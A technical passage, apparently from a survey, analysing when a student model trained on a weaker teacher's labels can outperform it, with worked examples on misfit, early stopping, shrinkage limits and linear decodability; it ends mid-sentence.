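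Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate three things that people call copying. A student can *represent* its teacher if some setting of its weights gives the teacher's answer to every input. It *fits* the weak labels if it gives the teacher's answers on its training examples. I will say it *copies* the teacher only if it also gives the teacher's answers on new examples.

Only copying rules out a gain, and it does so trivially, because a student with zero misfit has its teacher's error. A student that nearly copies its teacher can gain only a little. On yes/no questions the gain cannot exceed the misfit. Under squared error, as long as the misfit is no larger than the teacher's error,

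$$\text{gain}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\text{misfit}\times\text{teacher's error}}-\text{misfit},$$

so a student with a misfit of 0.01 can improve on a teacher with an error of 0.40 by at most about 0.12. These limits concern misfit over the whole distribution. Misfit on the training examples can be zero while the misfit on new ones is large.

### Fitting the labels without copying the teacher

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. The true label $y$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the student's first feature is $y$ itself. The teacher's first feature is a noisy version of $y$, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent Gaussian noise. Each model also has a huge number of other features that contain only faint random noise.

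The teacher learns from true labels. The best it can do is multiply its first feature by $\sqrt{0.6}$, so it predicts about $0.6y+0.49\zeta$. Its error is $0.4^2+0.49^2=0.16+0.24=0.40$.

The student then fits these predictions almost perfectly. A weight of 0.6 on its first feature fits the $0.6y$ part. None of its features contains $\zeta$, so it can fit the remaining $0.49\zeta$ only by memorizing each training example's noise pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 weak labels and 10 million noise features. The noise patterns of any two inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so the student can correct its answer on one training example without disturbing the others. A new input's pattern is also nearly perpendicular to all 1,000 training patterns, so corrections with a typical size of 0.49 on their own examples add up to only about 0.005 on the new input. The student therefore predicts about $0.6y$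 on new inputs, and its error is $0.4^2=0.16$.

The student could also have memorized $0.6y$, but its bias toward small weights favours using the first feature, as in Wu and Sahai's model. This requires the total variance of the noise features to be small compared with the number of weak labels.

The misfit is close to zero on the training examples and 0.24 on new ones, and the gain is also 0.24. Charikar and colleagues' theorem gives the same result for a student whose only feature is $y$. So on new inputs, a student that overfits in this way behaves like one with a much smaller function class, the multiples of $y$. It removes the error in $\zeta$ but still shrinks $y$ to $0.6y$.

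Xue and colleagues prove a more general version. They divide a model's features into principal ones, whose behaviour in the sample reflects the whole distribution, and the rest. Up to small terms, the student inherits only the part of the teacher's error that its principal features can express. The student can fit the weak labels almost exactly and still have a lower error than its teacher under three conditions: the remaining features are numerous and uniform enough to absorb any leftover error, the student would be nearly perfect if trained on true labels, and the inherited error is smaller than the teacher's error by a fixed amount.

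They object that Lang and colleagues attribute error correction to underfitting alone. That is a fair criticism of the intuition that a student does not fit wrong labels because doing so would make it miss too many right ones, but it is less fair to the theorems, which define misfit and robustness over the whole distribution. A student that is wrong at isolated training points and right around them would fail full robustness, since every neighbour of such a point would itself neighbour a point with a different answer. But the student could easily satisfy the average robustness of Theorem 4.3, because isolated points have almost no probability. For this student, the separate step of estimating misfit on the distribution from misfit on the sample fails.

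### A perfect fit can help or hurt

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies a linear model that repeatedly learns from its own predictions. The model first fits noisy true labels. In each later round, the previous model acts as the teacher and labels a fresh set of inputs, and the new model, the student, fits those labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. The teacher and student use the same features and training rule.

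Suppose there are twice as many features as labels in each round. One direction has 25 times the variance of the others and contains the whole truth, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. With a noise variance of 0.2 in the original labels, their formulas give these errors for a very large model:

| Rounds of refitting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
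| Error | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.12 |

Each round keeps 25/26 of the signal on average but only half of the squared error that noise causes in the other directions. The refitting also adds a little new error. At first there is a lot of noise to remove, so the student beats its teacher. By the fifth round, losing signal adds more error than removing noise eliminates, and the student does worse than its teacher. The student fits its labels perfectly in both cases, so a perfect fit on the training examples does not determine whether the student beats its teacher.

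### When fitting becomes copying

All these students have more features than weak labels, so many functions fit the labels, and the training rule determines which one the student learns. Each additional label leaves fewer functions that fit. In a linear model with as many labels as features, normally only one set of weights fits, and if the student can represent the teacher, those are the teacher's weights. With that many labels, Zeinalpour and Najafi's regression student therefore reproduces its teacher, and Wu and colleagues likewise find that refitting changes nothing.

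With unlimited labels, the argument no longer depends on linearity. The training examples cover the whole distribution, so any student that fits them exactly has zero misfit. A student can therefore beat its teacher only if it cannot represent the teacher or if its training rule keeps it from the best fit.

Only the training rule can stop the student in Medvedev and colleagues' paper from copying its teacher's errors, because that student has unlimited labels and can represent its teacher. Medvedev and colleagues say the student needs early stopping because it is more expressive than the teacher and would otherwise replicate its mistakes. But the unlimited labels are part of the reason too. Wu and Sahai's student is also more expressive than its teacher, yet it avoids copying because its labels are limited. Besides early stopping, a ridge penalty can keep a student with unlimited labels from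 copying.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* tracks the student's error throughout training in the same kind of network. Its formulas, which rely on a Gaussian approximation, split the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average student over random draws of the teacher's features, and variance is the scatter of individual students around that average. Bias falls during training and variance rises. Suppose the truth consists of components that the student learns at equal speed, and the teacher's error is 0.10. The student's bias then falls from 1 to 0.01 while its variance rises from 0 to 0.09, so a fully trained student has exactly the teacher's error. Stopping early helps if most of the fall in bias comes before most of the rise in variance.

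A student that cannot represent its teacher does not need to stop learning from it. This is why more labels helped Zeinalpour and Najafi's random-feature student once its number of features was the bottleneck. If the student's labels and features both outnumbered the input coordinates, it would copy the teacher exactly.

Li and Cai give the exact condition for a student that finds the best fit within a linear subspace and has unlimited labels:

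$$\text{gain}=\text{teacher's error outside the subspace}-\text{truth outside the subspace},$$

with both measured as average squares. Suppose the student has only the feature $x_1$ and the teacher is at $(1.2,\,0.5)$. If the truth is $(1,\,0.1)$, the student avoids an error of $0.4^2=0.16$ on $x_2$ and loses a true component of $0.1^2=0.01$, for a gain of 0.15. If the truth is $(1,\,0.3)$, it avoids 0.04 and loses 0.09, so it does worse than its teacher. Being unable to represent the teacher's error is therefore necessary for gain in this setting, but it is not enough.

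There is some evidence that extra labels eventually remove the gain in language models too. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Distillation scaling laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025), in which students with far more capacity than their teachers lost their advantage as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

### Scarce and abundant labels in a nonlinear student

Oh and colleagues show that a student can also lose its advantage when nothing forces it to copy the teacher. In their three-patch model, the teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies one filter to each patch and adds up the results. The teacher can only guess on inputs with no easy pattern, while the two-layer ReLU student can learn the hard patterns too.

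The student can reduce its training loss by learning the patterns, which recur across examples, or by memorizing the noise, which is different in every example. When weak labels are scarce, memorizing dominates, and the student ends up fitting every label. Whether this overfitting is benign depends on

$$B=\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of weak labels, $p_b$ the share of inputs with both an easy and a hard pattern, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard patterns, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance per coordinate and $d$ the dimension of a patch. If $B$ is above some constant, the student's error on inputs with only hard patterns is exponentially small in $B$. If $B$ is below another constant, the earlier lower bound on the student's error applies, which is proportional to the share of such inputs. The theorem does not give values for the constants, but since they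 do not depend on the size of the problem, it locates the boundary up to a constant factor.

A rough calculation explains the formula. The teacher correctly labels inputs that contain both kinds of pattern, so over $n$ examples the student's response to a hard pattern grows in proportion to $n\,p_b\|\nu\|^2$. The memorized noise also affects new inputs, but with random signs, so its effect grows only like $\sqrt n\,\sigma^2\sqrt d$. Dividing the first quantity by the second and squaring gives $B$. Survival and contamination compete in the same way in Wu and Sahai's model.

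In the simulations, $B$ was about 0.5 for the unsuccessful student with 75 weak labels and about 13.5 for the successful one with 2,000. These runs illustrate the theorem but do not strictly test it, because its condition for scarce data would allow only about 114 labels at these settings, even with every unspecified constant set to 1.

When labels are abundant, the student learns the patterns before it memorizes much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that if training stops at a suitable early point, the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. Its error on new inputs is also close to zero.

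In a simulation with 20,000 weak labels, the student became almost perfectly accurate on new inputs while it still agreed with the weak labels about as often as the teacher was correct. With more training, it fitted more of the weak labels and its accuracy on new inputs fell. Oh and colleagues report that such students often level off at or below the teacher's accuracy. They do not prove this, but they suggest that once the student answers correctly with confidence, correctly labelled examples hardly affect its weights. The wrongly labelled ones still have a large loss, so they dominate the updates and can undo what the student has learned about hard patterns.

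This decline has a different cause from the one in Medvedev and colleagues' model. The simulated student had 200,000 trainable weights for 20,000 labels, so these counts alone don't imply that fitting the labels means copying the teacher. A function that fits the labels and generalizes well may exist, but gradient descent finds a worse one.

Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They paired images that were both even or both odd, dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard, and replaced the borders with noise. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. A small fully connected network trained on 500 true labels was the teacher, and a convolutional network was the student:

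| Weak labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | 0.7 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. But these are averages over five runs, and the standard deviation of the student's accuracy was between 1.2 and 4.0 points, so the fall in particular could be due to chance.

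### A conjectured regime of imitation

Wu and Sahai expect a third outcome besides near-perfect accuracy and random guessing. In this outcome, which they call weak imitation, the student learns to give the teacher's answers on new inputs. They conjecture that this can occur with far fewer labels than features if the student's features have three levels of variance instead of two.

In the conjectured case, most of the teacher's weight lies in a direction that has low variance among the teacher's features but intermediate variance among the student's. Suppose the student has 100 million features, most of variance 1. The truth lies in a direction of variance 10,000, and the teacher's error lies partly in a direction of variance 100. With minimum-norm interpolation, the student learns roughly a share

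$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda+d}$$

of the teacher's component in a direction of variance $\lambda$, where $n$ is the number of weak labels and $d$ the number of features. Rescale both directions to variance 1, and let the truth be $(1,0)$ and the teacher $(0.9,\,0.3)$, with an error of 0.10:

| Weak labels | Share learned, true direction | Share learned, other direction | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
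| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.034 |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 91% | 0.085 |

With 10 million labels, the student is already close to imitating its teacher, even though it has ten times as many features as labels. Lowering the intermediate variance would delay this imitation and widen the range in which the student does well, as Wu and Sahai expect. The calculation assumes numerical labels and a single direction of error, so it makes their conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it for classification.

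### Which restraints are needed for gain

The cases above settle most versions of the claim that something must stop the student from copying:

| Proposed requirement | Needed for gain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The student cannot represent the teacher | No | Wu and Sahai's student can, and wins |
| The student leaves some weak labels unfitted | No | Wu and Sahai's student fits them all |
| The student stops before convergence | No | Zeinalpour and Najafi's student converges and wins |
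| With unlimited labels, the student cannot represent the teacher or its training rule keeps it from the best fit | Yes | Otherwise its misfit is zero |
| The student differs from the teacher on new inputs | Yes | Zero misfit means zero gain |

Early stopping is therefore necessary only in some models. It is necessary in Medvedev and colleagues' model because the student has unlimited labels, enough features to represent the teacher, and nothing else to keep it from copying the teacher's errors. In Oh and colleagues' model, early stopping helps the student when labels are abundant but isn't necessary when they are scarcer.

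## How accurate must the teacher be, and must the student be stronger?

A bad teacher can limit even a student that avoids copying its errors, since the student may have no other source of information about the task. Medvedev and colleagues prove that under squared error, for many training methods, a student's error can't be much smaller than the square of its teacher's. But in Wu and Sahai's classification model, a student can be almost perfect even when its teacher is barely better than guessing.

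### A quadratic limit

The limit depends on a property called shrinkage-optimality. A predictor $f$ is shrinkage-optimal for its training target $h$ if scaling $f$ down towards zero never improves the fit:

$$E[(f-h)^2]\ \le\ E[(cf-h)^2]\quad\text{for every } 0\le c\le 1.$$

With unlimited data, many training methods are shrinkage-optimal. Choosing the best fit in a class qualifies if the class contains every scaled-down version of its members, as a class of linear heads does. Early stopping from zero weights and ridge regression also qualify, because both multiply each of the teacher's coefficients by a factor between 0 and 1.

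Let $\|f\|^2$ denote $E[f^2]$. Lowering $c$ slightly below 1 changes the squared error in proportion to $E[fh]-\|f\|^2$, so shrinkage-optimality means $\|f\|^2\le E[fh]$. Since $E[fh]\le\|f\|\,\|h\|$, this gives $\|f\|\le\|h\|$, so a student that is shrinkage-optimal for its teacher cannot have a larger norm than the teacher.

Now scale the truth $g$ to have norm 1, so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. If the teacher $w$ is shrinkage-optimal for the truth and has error $L$, then

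$$L=1-2E[wg]+\|w\|^2\ \le\ 1-\|w\|^2.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 thus has a norm of at most $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$, and so does its student. The student's norm is at least 0.051 below the truth's, so its error is at least $0.051^2\approx0.0026$.

Medvedev and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 gives a higher floor. The condition $\|s\|^2\le E[sw]$ confines the student $s$ to a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher. The distance from the truth to that ball gives

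$$\text{student's error}\ \ge\ \tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac34L^2.$$

The sharper form gives about 0.009 for a teacher error of 0.1 and about 0.65 for an error of 0.9. The simpler form is exact at $L=2/3$, where both forms equal 1/3.

In the earlier two-direction example, with the truth at $(1,0)$ and the teacher at $(0.9,\,0.3)$, the early-stopped student had an error of 0.011, close to the floor of 0.009. A student whose only feature points along $(0.908,\,0.025)$ would reach the floor exactly, but choosing that feature would require knowing the truth.

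The theorem limits how much the student can improve on the teacher, but it doesn't set a minimum teacher accuracy for improvement. Its lower bound on the student's error is below the teacher's error whenever the teacher's error is between 0 and 1. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does too.

### Chains of students and two exceptions

Burns and colleagues tried passing labels along a chain of increasingly large models, each learning from the one before. The norm argument also covers chains. If each student is shrinkage-optimal for its own teacher, the norm never increases along the chain, so the last student's error is at least $(1-\sqrt{1-L})^2$:

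| First teacher's error | Lowest possible error, one student | Lowest possible error, any chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A long chain can get close to the last column because it turns the prediction towards the truth in small steps, and each step barely shortens the prediction. But even an infinitely long chain cannot produce an accurate student from a teacher with an error of 0.9.

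The limit can fail if the student starts from a pretrained top layer instead of zero weights. Suppose the truth is $(1,0)$, the two features vary equally, and the teacher is at $(0.1,\,0.3)$, with an error of 0.90. A student that starts at $(1.2,\,-0.2)$ has an error of 0.08 before training on weak labels. If it moves a fifth of the way to the teacher, it reaches $(0.98,\,-0.1)$, and its error falls to about 0.01, far below the teacher's. This exception matters for language models, where Yao and colleagues found that gain emerged only as pretraining progressed.

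The limit can also fail if the student's class does not contain the zero function. Suppose the true weight vector is $(1,0)$, the teacher's is $(0.05,\,0)$, and the student can use only vectors of length 1. The teacher's vector points in the right direction, but its predictions are far too small, so its error is 0.90. The nearest vector available to the student is the true one.

### Near-perfect students of near-random teachers

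Classification accuracy depends only on the sign of a score. Suppose the true answers are +1 and −1, and a student always predicts 0.05 times the truth. Its squared error is $0.95^2$, or about 0.90, but it gets every sign right. A floor of 0.65 on the squared error therefore doesn't imply that any answers are wrong. A low squared error does guarantee few wrong signs, because each one adds at least 1 to the total squared error, so the proportion of wrong signs cannot exceed the average squared error.

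Wu and Sahai's student behaves much like this example. By the earlier rough calculation, the size of its true signal is about $\rho\,n^{u-(q+r)}$, where $\rho$ is at most 1. The theorem requires $u<q+r$, so the signal shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The contamination shrinks too, and when the student succeeds, it shrinks faster than the signal. In the limit, the student then classifies almost perfectly, but its squared error is about the same as if it always predicted zero. Taking the sign of each score would remove almost all of that error, but the result would no longer be in a class that contains zero.

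The difference in loss is enough to reconcile the two results, but their training also differs. Medvedev and colleagues' models fit the whole distribution, while Wu and Sahai's fit finite samples. Scaling down a model that interpolates its training labels would worsen its perfect fit, so the model is shrinkage-optimal on those examples, but it may not be on new ones. The labels in the classification model are always +1 or −1. If nearly half are wrong, the teacher's squared error as a labeller is close to 2, so always predicting zero would be better.

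If the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal, the student can improve on it by an unlimited amount, even under squared error. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0)$ and noise has given the teacher weights of $(1,\,10)$. The teacher's error is 100, but a student whose only feature is $x_1$ learns the true weights exactly. Moniri and Hassani's under-regularized teacher is a milder example.

### When the teacher's small error cannot be removed

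How much a student can improve also depends on the kind of error its teacher makes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) examines this in Medvedev and colleagues' setting, where a very wide student stops training early. The target function is a sum of polynomials of different degrees on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The student learns the low-degree components first, and a teacher with $d^\alpha$ units can learn components of degree below $\alpha$.

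Its formulas also imply that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher, averaged over its possible random features, leaves a share $u_j$ of the truth in direction $j$ unlearned. The formula for the teacher's error is then the average of $u_j$, weighted by how much of the truth lies in each direction. On average, the student leaves at least as large a share unlearned, so its error is at least the same weighted average of $u_j^2$. The bound follows because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. It has no factor of 3/4 because these formulas describe typical random features instead of the most favourable ones.

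If the truth has a single degree $k$ and $\alpha>k$, a student that stops training at the right time reaches this floor up to constants. With a degree-two truth and $d^3$ units, the teacher's error is of order $1/d$ and the student's $1/d^2$. Medvedev and colleagues' corresponding theorem requires at least about $d^4$ units. The newer result relies on a Gaussian approximation, but it agreed closely with simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions.

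For a truth with several degrees, suppose the student stops once it has learned the components up to degree $\gamma$, where $\gamma<\alpha$. The condition is then

$$\text{gain}\iff\text{size of the truth above degree }\gamma\ \text{ is negligible compared with the teacher's error}.$$

"Size" means average squared value. "Gain" has a stricter meaning here than elsewhere, in that the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's must shrink as a power of $d$. A student that beats its teacher by only a constant factor does not meet this requirement.

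Suppose the truth has degree two except for a proportion of order $1/d$, which has degree four. A teacher with $d^3$ units learns the degree-two part but almost none of the degree-four part. Its error is of order $1/d$, the same as when the truth is purely degree two. The student's error is now also at least of order $1/d$, whatever its stopping time, because early stopping can suppress errors from the teacher's random features but can't restore a component missing from the labels. The student can therefore improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

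With more units, the teacher can learn both components, and the student then improves on the teacher by a power of $d$ over a range of stopping times. The improvement may still fall short of quadratic, because the best stopping time differs between the components. By the time the student has learned the small component, it has also learned some of the teacher's error on the large one. For example, if the teacher has $d^5$ units and the degree-four component is of order $d^{-5}$, the teacher's error is of order $d^{-3}$ and the best student's error is of order $d^{-5}$, which is the teacher's error to the power 5/3 rather than 2.

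### Noisy teachers and better scaling laws

With finite, noisy data, a student can improve on a teacher that never becomes accurate. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* analyses how quickly both models' errors fall as the teacher gets more true labels. It assumes that the variances of the directions and the coefficients of the true function follow power laws, so later directions matter less and less.

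The main quantity is the number of directions each model learns. Suppose there are a million noisy true labels and the $k$-th direction has variance $k^{-2}$. Let the squared coefficient of the truth in that direction be $k^{-3}$. Learning $K$ directions from true labels costs an error of order $K/1{,}000{,}000$ from noise and $1/K^2$ from the directions left out. If both models have very many random features and the student has enough weak labels, the errors are, ignoring constants:

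| Model | Directions learned | Error from noise | Error from omitted truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with too small a penalty | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Its student, well tuned | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Teacher with the best penalty | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The student improves by ignoring 900 directions in which its teacher learned mostly noise. In the extreme case, the teacher fits about as many directions as it has labels, and its error does not shrink as the data grow. A well-tuned student's error can still shrink at the best possible rate for this kind of problem, provided the true signal is not too concentrated in the leading directions. Medvedev and colleagues' limit does not apply, because a teacher this noisy is not shrinkage-optimal.

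However, no student in this model can achieve a better rate than a teacher with the best penalty and number of features. This is consistent with Medvedev and colleagues' positive results because their teacher makes the best use of its features but has too few of them. A teacher with more features would have had a lower error.

The same analysis shows that, to improve the scaling law, the number of directions the student learns must be of a smaller order than the number its teacher learns. The successful student is simpler in this sense, but it can have either fewer or more features than its teacher. With unlimited weak labels, the penalty has no effect in this model, so the student must have fewer features than its teacher to filter out the noise. If missing features cause most of the teacher's error, the student needs more features than the teacher, and the truth must lie mostly in the leading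 directions. Requiring the student to have "more capacity" would therefore be right only in the second case.

### Students that are no stronger than their teachers

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that the student need not be stronger than its teacher, since their first student has the same model class and training rule as its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Scott Geng, Dutch Hansen and Jerry Li, May 2026) makes a broader claim. According to an automated summary by the AI news site PulseAugur, the student outperforms its teacher without having more capacity, and the effect extends to simple linear models under certain data distributions. The models are logistic, meaning they turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Zeinalpour and Najafi group this result with Medvedev and colleagues' because both depend on stopping training before the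 student converges.

The earlier two-direction example of early stopping also works for a logistic student with the same features as its teacher. The inputs are Gaussian, with independent features of variance 1 and 0.01, and all weights are given for features rescaled to variance 1. The true label is the sign of the first feature, and the teacher's weights are again $(0.9,\,0.3)$. If the student starts from zero and takes a small gradient step on the teacher's labels, each of its weights is proportional to the teacher's weight times the feature's original variance, so the student's weights are proportional to $(0.9,\,0.003)$.

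A linear classifier's error rate here is its angle from the true classifier divided by 180°. The teacher is off by 18.4°, so it is wrong 10% of the time, while the student is off by 0.2° and is wrong 0.1% of the time.

As before, the gain depends on the true direction. If the truth is the sign of the second feature and the teacher's weights are $(0.3,\,0.9)$, the teacher is again wrong 10% of the time. The student's weights are then proportional to $(0.3,\,0.009)$, and it is wrong 49% of the time. The mirror-image argument also applies here. Reflecting the true direction across the line halfway between the student's and the teacher's directions gives another linear classifier, and if that classifier is the truth, the two models swap error rates. A claim that gain is nearly inevitable must therefore depend on how the teacher got its labels or on which truths the data distribution favours.

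There is a plausible reason why gain could be common even so. Under squared error, suppose training moves the student in a straight line from its initial predictor $s_0$ towards the teacher. Stopping slightly short of the teacher gives a gain exactly when

$$E[(w-g)(s_0-g)]\ <\ E[(w-g)^2].$$

If the initial student's errors are uncorrelated with the teacher's, the left-hand side is zero, so the student can beat any imperfect teacher. The initial student can be much worse than the teacher, as long as its mistakes are different. Somerstep and colleagues' condition for a small penalty to help is a special case of this inequality. If the student starts at zero, the inequality holds only when the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. The student then only corrects the teacher's excessive scale, which does not change any signs.

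Wu and Sahai, however, remark that a model cannot improve on itself in their setting. By their formula, when the two models are equal, the required number of weak labels exceeds the theorem's upper limit of $n^{q+r}$ whenever the teacher fails.

That formula contains the step with the apparently missing factor, however, and correcting it seems to reverse the conclusion. Give both models the exponents $(p,q,r)=(1.8,\,1.02,\,0.4)$. The rough calculation puts the teacher's ratio of signal to contamination at about $n^{-0.02}$, so its accuracy tends to 50%, though extremely slowly. A student with the same features and $n^{1.2}$ weak labels has a ratio of about

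$$n^{-0.02}\times n^{0.08}=n^{0.06},$$

so its accuracy tends to 100%. The first factor is the loss from using weak labels, and the second is the ratio that the same number of true labels would give. The student does better because it has more labels than the teacher had. This calculation is not a proof, but it leaves little reason to think that equal models rule out gain in this setting.

### The kind of difference that matters

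When both models have the same features, the useful difference between them can come from the training procedure. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, study linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Each example is used once, and the step size halves at regular intervals. With $N$ examples and an initial step size $\gamma_0$, training essentially learns only the directions whose variance exceeds

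$$\frac{2\ln N\,\log_2N}{\gamma_0N}.$$

Suppose the directions have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and both models train on a million examples. A teacher with a step size of 0.1 has a threshold of about 0.0055, so it learns the first 13 directions. A student with a step size of 0.01 has a threshold of 0.055 and learns only the first four. If the true signal lies in those four, the student keeps most of it and avoids the teacher's noise in the other nine. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this spectral denoising, and they use it to explain gains from both weaker and identical teachers.

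The two models can also differ in their features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that fine-tuning often takes place in a low-dimensional space. Its teacher and student each use a subspace of features that can express the truth almost exactly, so most of the error comes from noise in the teacher's training labels. The student inherits the teacher's noise in the directions that the two subspaces share. It cannot express the rest, which therefore acts like random label noise and mostly averages out.

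Let the teacher have $d_w$ features, the student $d_s$, and let $d_{\cap}$ of them be common to both, with the others uncorrelated. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ true labels and $N$ weak labels, both much more numerous than the features, the errors are approximately

$$\text{teacher: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,d_w,\qquad \text{student: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d_\cap+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_\cap)\right).$$

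The teacher's error is $\sigma^2/n$ per feature. The student keeps that error on the features they share and reduces the rest to $d_s/N$ of its size, so its error is lower than the teacher's whenever the teacher has features that the student lacks.

This doesn't require the student to be the better model. Let model A have 50 features and model B have 20, with 10 in common, and suppose the truth lies in those 10. With a noise variance of 1, 1,000 true labels and 2,000 weak labels, the errors are:

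| Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.050 | 0.0104 |
| B | A | 0.020 | 0.0103 |
| A | A | 0.050 | 0.050 |

B is clearly better than A when both are trained on true labels. A still improves on B when it learns from B's labels, because half of B's noise lies in features that A does not have. A gains nothing by learning from the labels of a second copy of itself, because the copy has exactly the same features.

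## Must the truth be linearly decodable from the student's representation?

Dong and colleagues assume that each model's features can express the truth almost exactly. Many other theorems similarly assume that the truth is linearly decodable from the student's representation, meaning that some weighted sum of its features reproduces the truth. Pretraining is not guaranteed to produce such features for every task, so it matters whether a student can beat its supervisor without them.

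The assumption arises because most theorists freeze the representation and train only a linear final layer, so the student can output only weighted sums of its features. Training is then a least-squares problem, and the errors often have explicit formulas. Xue and colleagues add that fine-tuning a language model often behaves roughly like training a linear model on features derived from the network's gradients. Moniri and Hassani reply that fine-tuning can go beyond this regime, and that Burns and colleagues got larger gains when they updated the features too.

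### The exact condition for fixed features

Suppose a student has fixed features and a linear final layer, and is trained under squared error on unlimited weak labels. Any function can be split into an inside part, which is the weighted sum of the student's features that fits it best, and an outside part, which is the remainder and is uncorrelated with every feature. For example, if the student's only feature is $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with it, and both have mean 0 and variance 1, then the inside part of $x_2$ is $0.6x_1$, which accounts for 36% of the variance of $x_2$.

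Write the teacher as $w=w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{out}}$ and the truth as $g=g_{\text{in}}+g_{\text{out}}$. The student fits the teacher as well as its features allow, so it learns $w_{\text{in}}$. Inside and outside parts are uncorrelated, so their squares add:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{teacher's error}&=E[(w_{\text{in}}-g_{\text{in}})^2]+E[(w_{\text{out}}-g_{\text{out}})^2],\\ \text{student's error}&=E[(w_{\text{in}}-g_{\text{in}})^2]+E[g_{\text{out}}^2].\end{aligned}$$

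The first term is the same in both lines, which leaves

$$\text{gain}=E[(w_{\text{out}}-g_{\text{out}})^2]-E[g_{\text{out}}^2].$$

This is Li and Cai's condition from earlier. The student beats the teacher if and only if the teacher's error outside the span of the student's features is larger than the part of the truth outside that span. If the truth is fully decodable, that part is zero, and the student beats the teacher unless it copies the teacher exactly.

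Now let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated, with $x_1$ still the student's only feature, and let the truth be $(1,\,0.2)$. Two different teachers produce the same student:

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, −0.3) | 0.26 | (1.1, 0) | 0.05 |
| (1.1, 0.3) | 0.02 | (1.1, 0) | 0.05 |

In both cases the student ignores $x_2$, whose true weight is 0.2, and this adds 0.04 to its error. Dropping $x_2$ helps a lot with the first teacher, whose weight on it has the wrong sign, but hurts with the second, whose weight is nearly right. In general, this student beats its teacher when the teacher's weight on $x_2$ is negative or above 0.4, twice the true value, and loses when the weight is between 0 and 0.4.

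A student can therefore beat its teacher without full decodability, but a guarantee that covers every teacher requires it. If any part of the truth lies outside the span of the student's representation, some teacher gets that part right and its student cannot reproduce it.

A student with fixed features can beat its teacher only if the part of the truth that is not linearly decodable from those features is smaller than the teacher's error. This holds for any training rule and any number of labels, because no weighted sum of the features can have an error below $E[g_{\text{out}}^2]$. The requirement is weaker than full decodability and allows much of the truth to be undecodable when the teacher is poor, but it becomes stricter as the teacher improves, until nearly all of the truth must be decodable.

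The undecodable part is also the error of the ceiling model, since the same student trained on unlimited true labels would learn $g_{\text{in}}$. Xue and colleagues prove an approximate version of this split for finite data. With little regularization and well-conditioned representations, the student's error is about the ceiling's error plus the average squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions, which they compare to the Pythagorean theorem. The weaker requirement therefore amounts to the ceiling beating the teacher, a mild condition that anyone with some true labels can check.

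Binary classification requires even less, because the features only need to separate the two answers. In Wu and Sahai's model, the true label is the sign of a Gaussian feature. The best multiple of that feature predicts the label with a squared error of $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$, but its sign is always right.

### A truth that no linear student can learn

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the truth be their product $x_1x_2$. Knowing one input doesn't help predict the product, so the product is uncorrelated with each input. The truth therefore has no component in the span of $x_1$, $x_2$ and a constant. A linear student of these inputs can do no better than predict zero every time, which gives an error of 1, so it can beat only a teacher whose error is greater than 1.

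Suppose the teacher predicts $0.8x_1x_2+0.3x_1$, with an error of 0.13. The linear student learns only $0.3x_1$, which is the teacher's mistake without the part the teacher got right, so its error is 1.09.

A hidden layer changes this. For these inputs, $x_1x_2=|x_1+x_2|-1$, so two ReLU units and a constant are enough to express the truth:

$$x_1x_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)-1.$$

If the student already has these two units and trains only its final layer, the truth is fully decodable and the student must do at least as well as its teacher. If it may alter the units as well, it can do more than express the truth. The function

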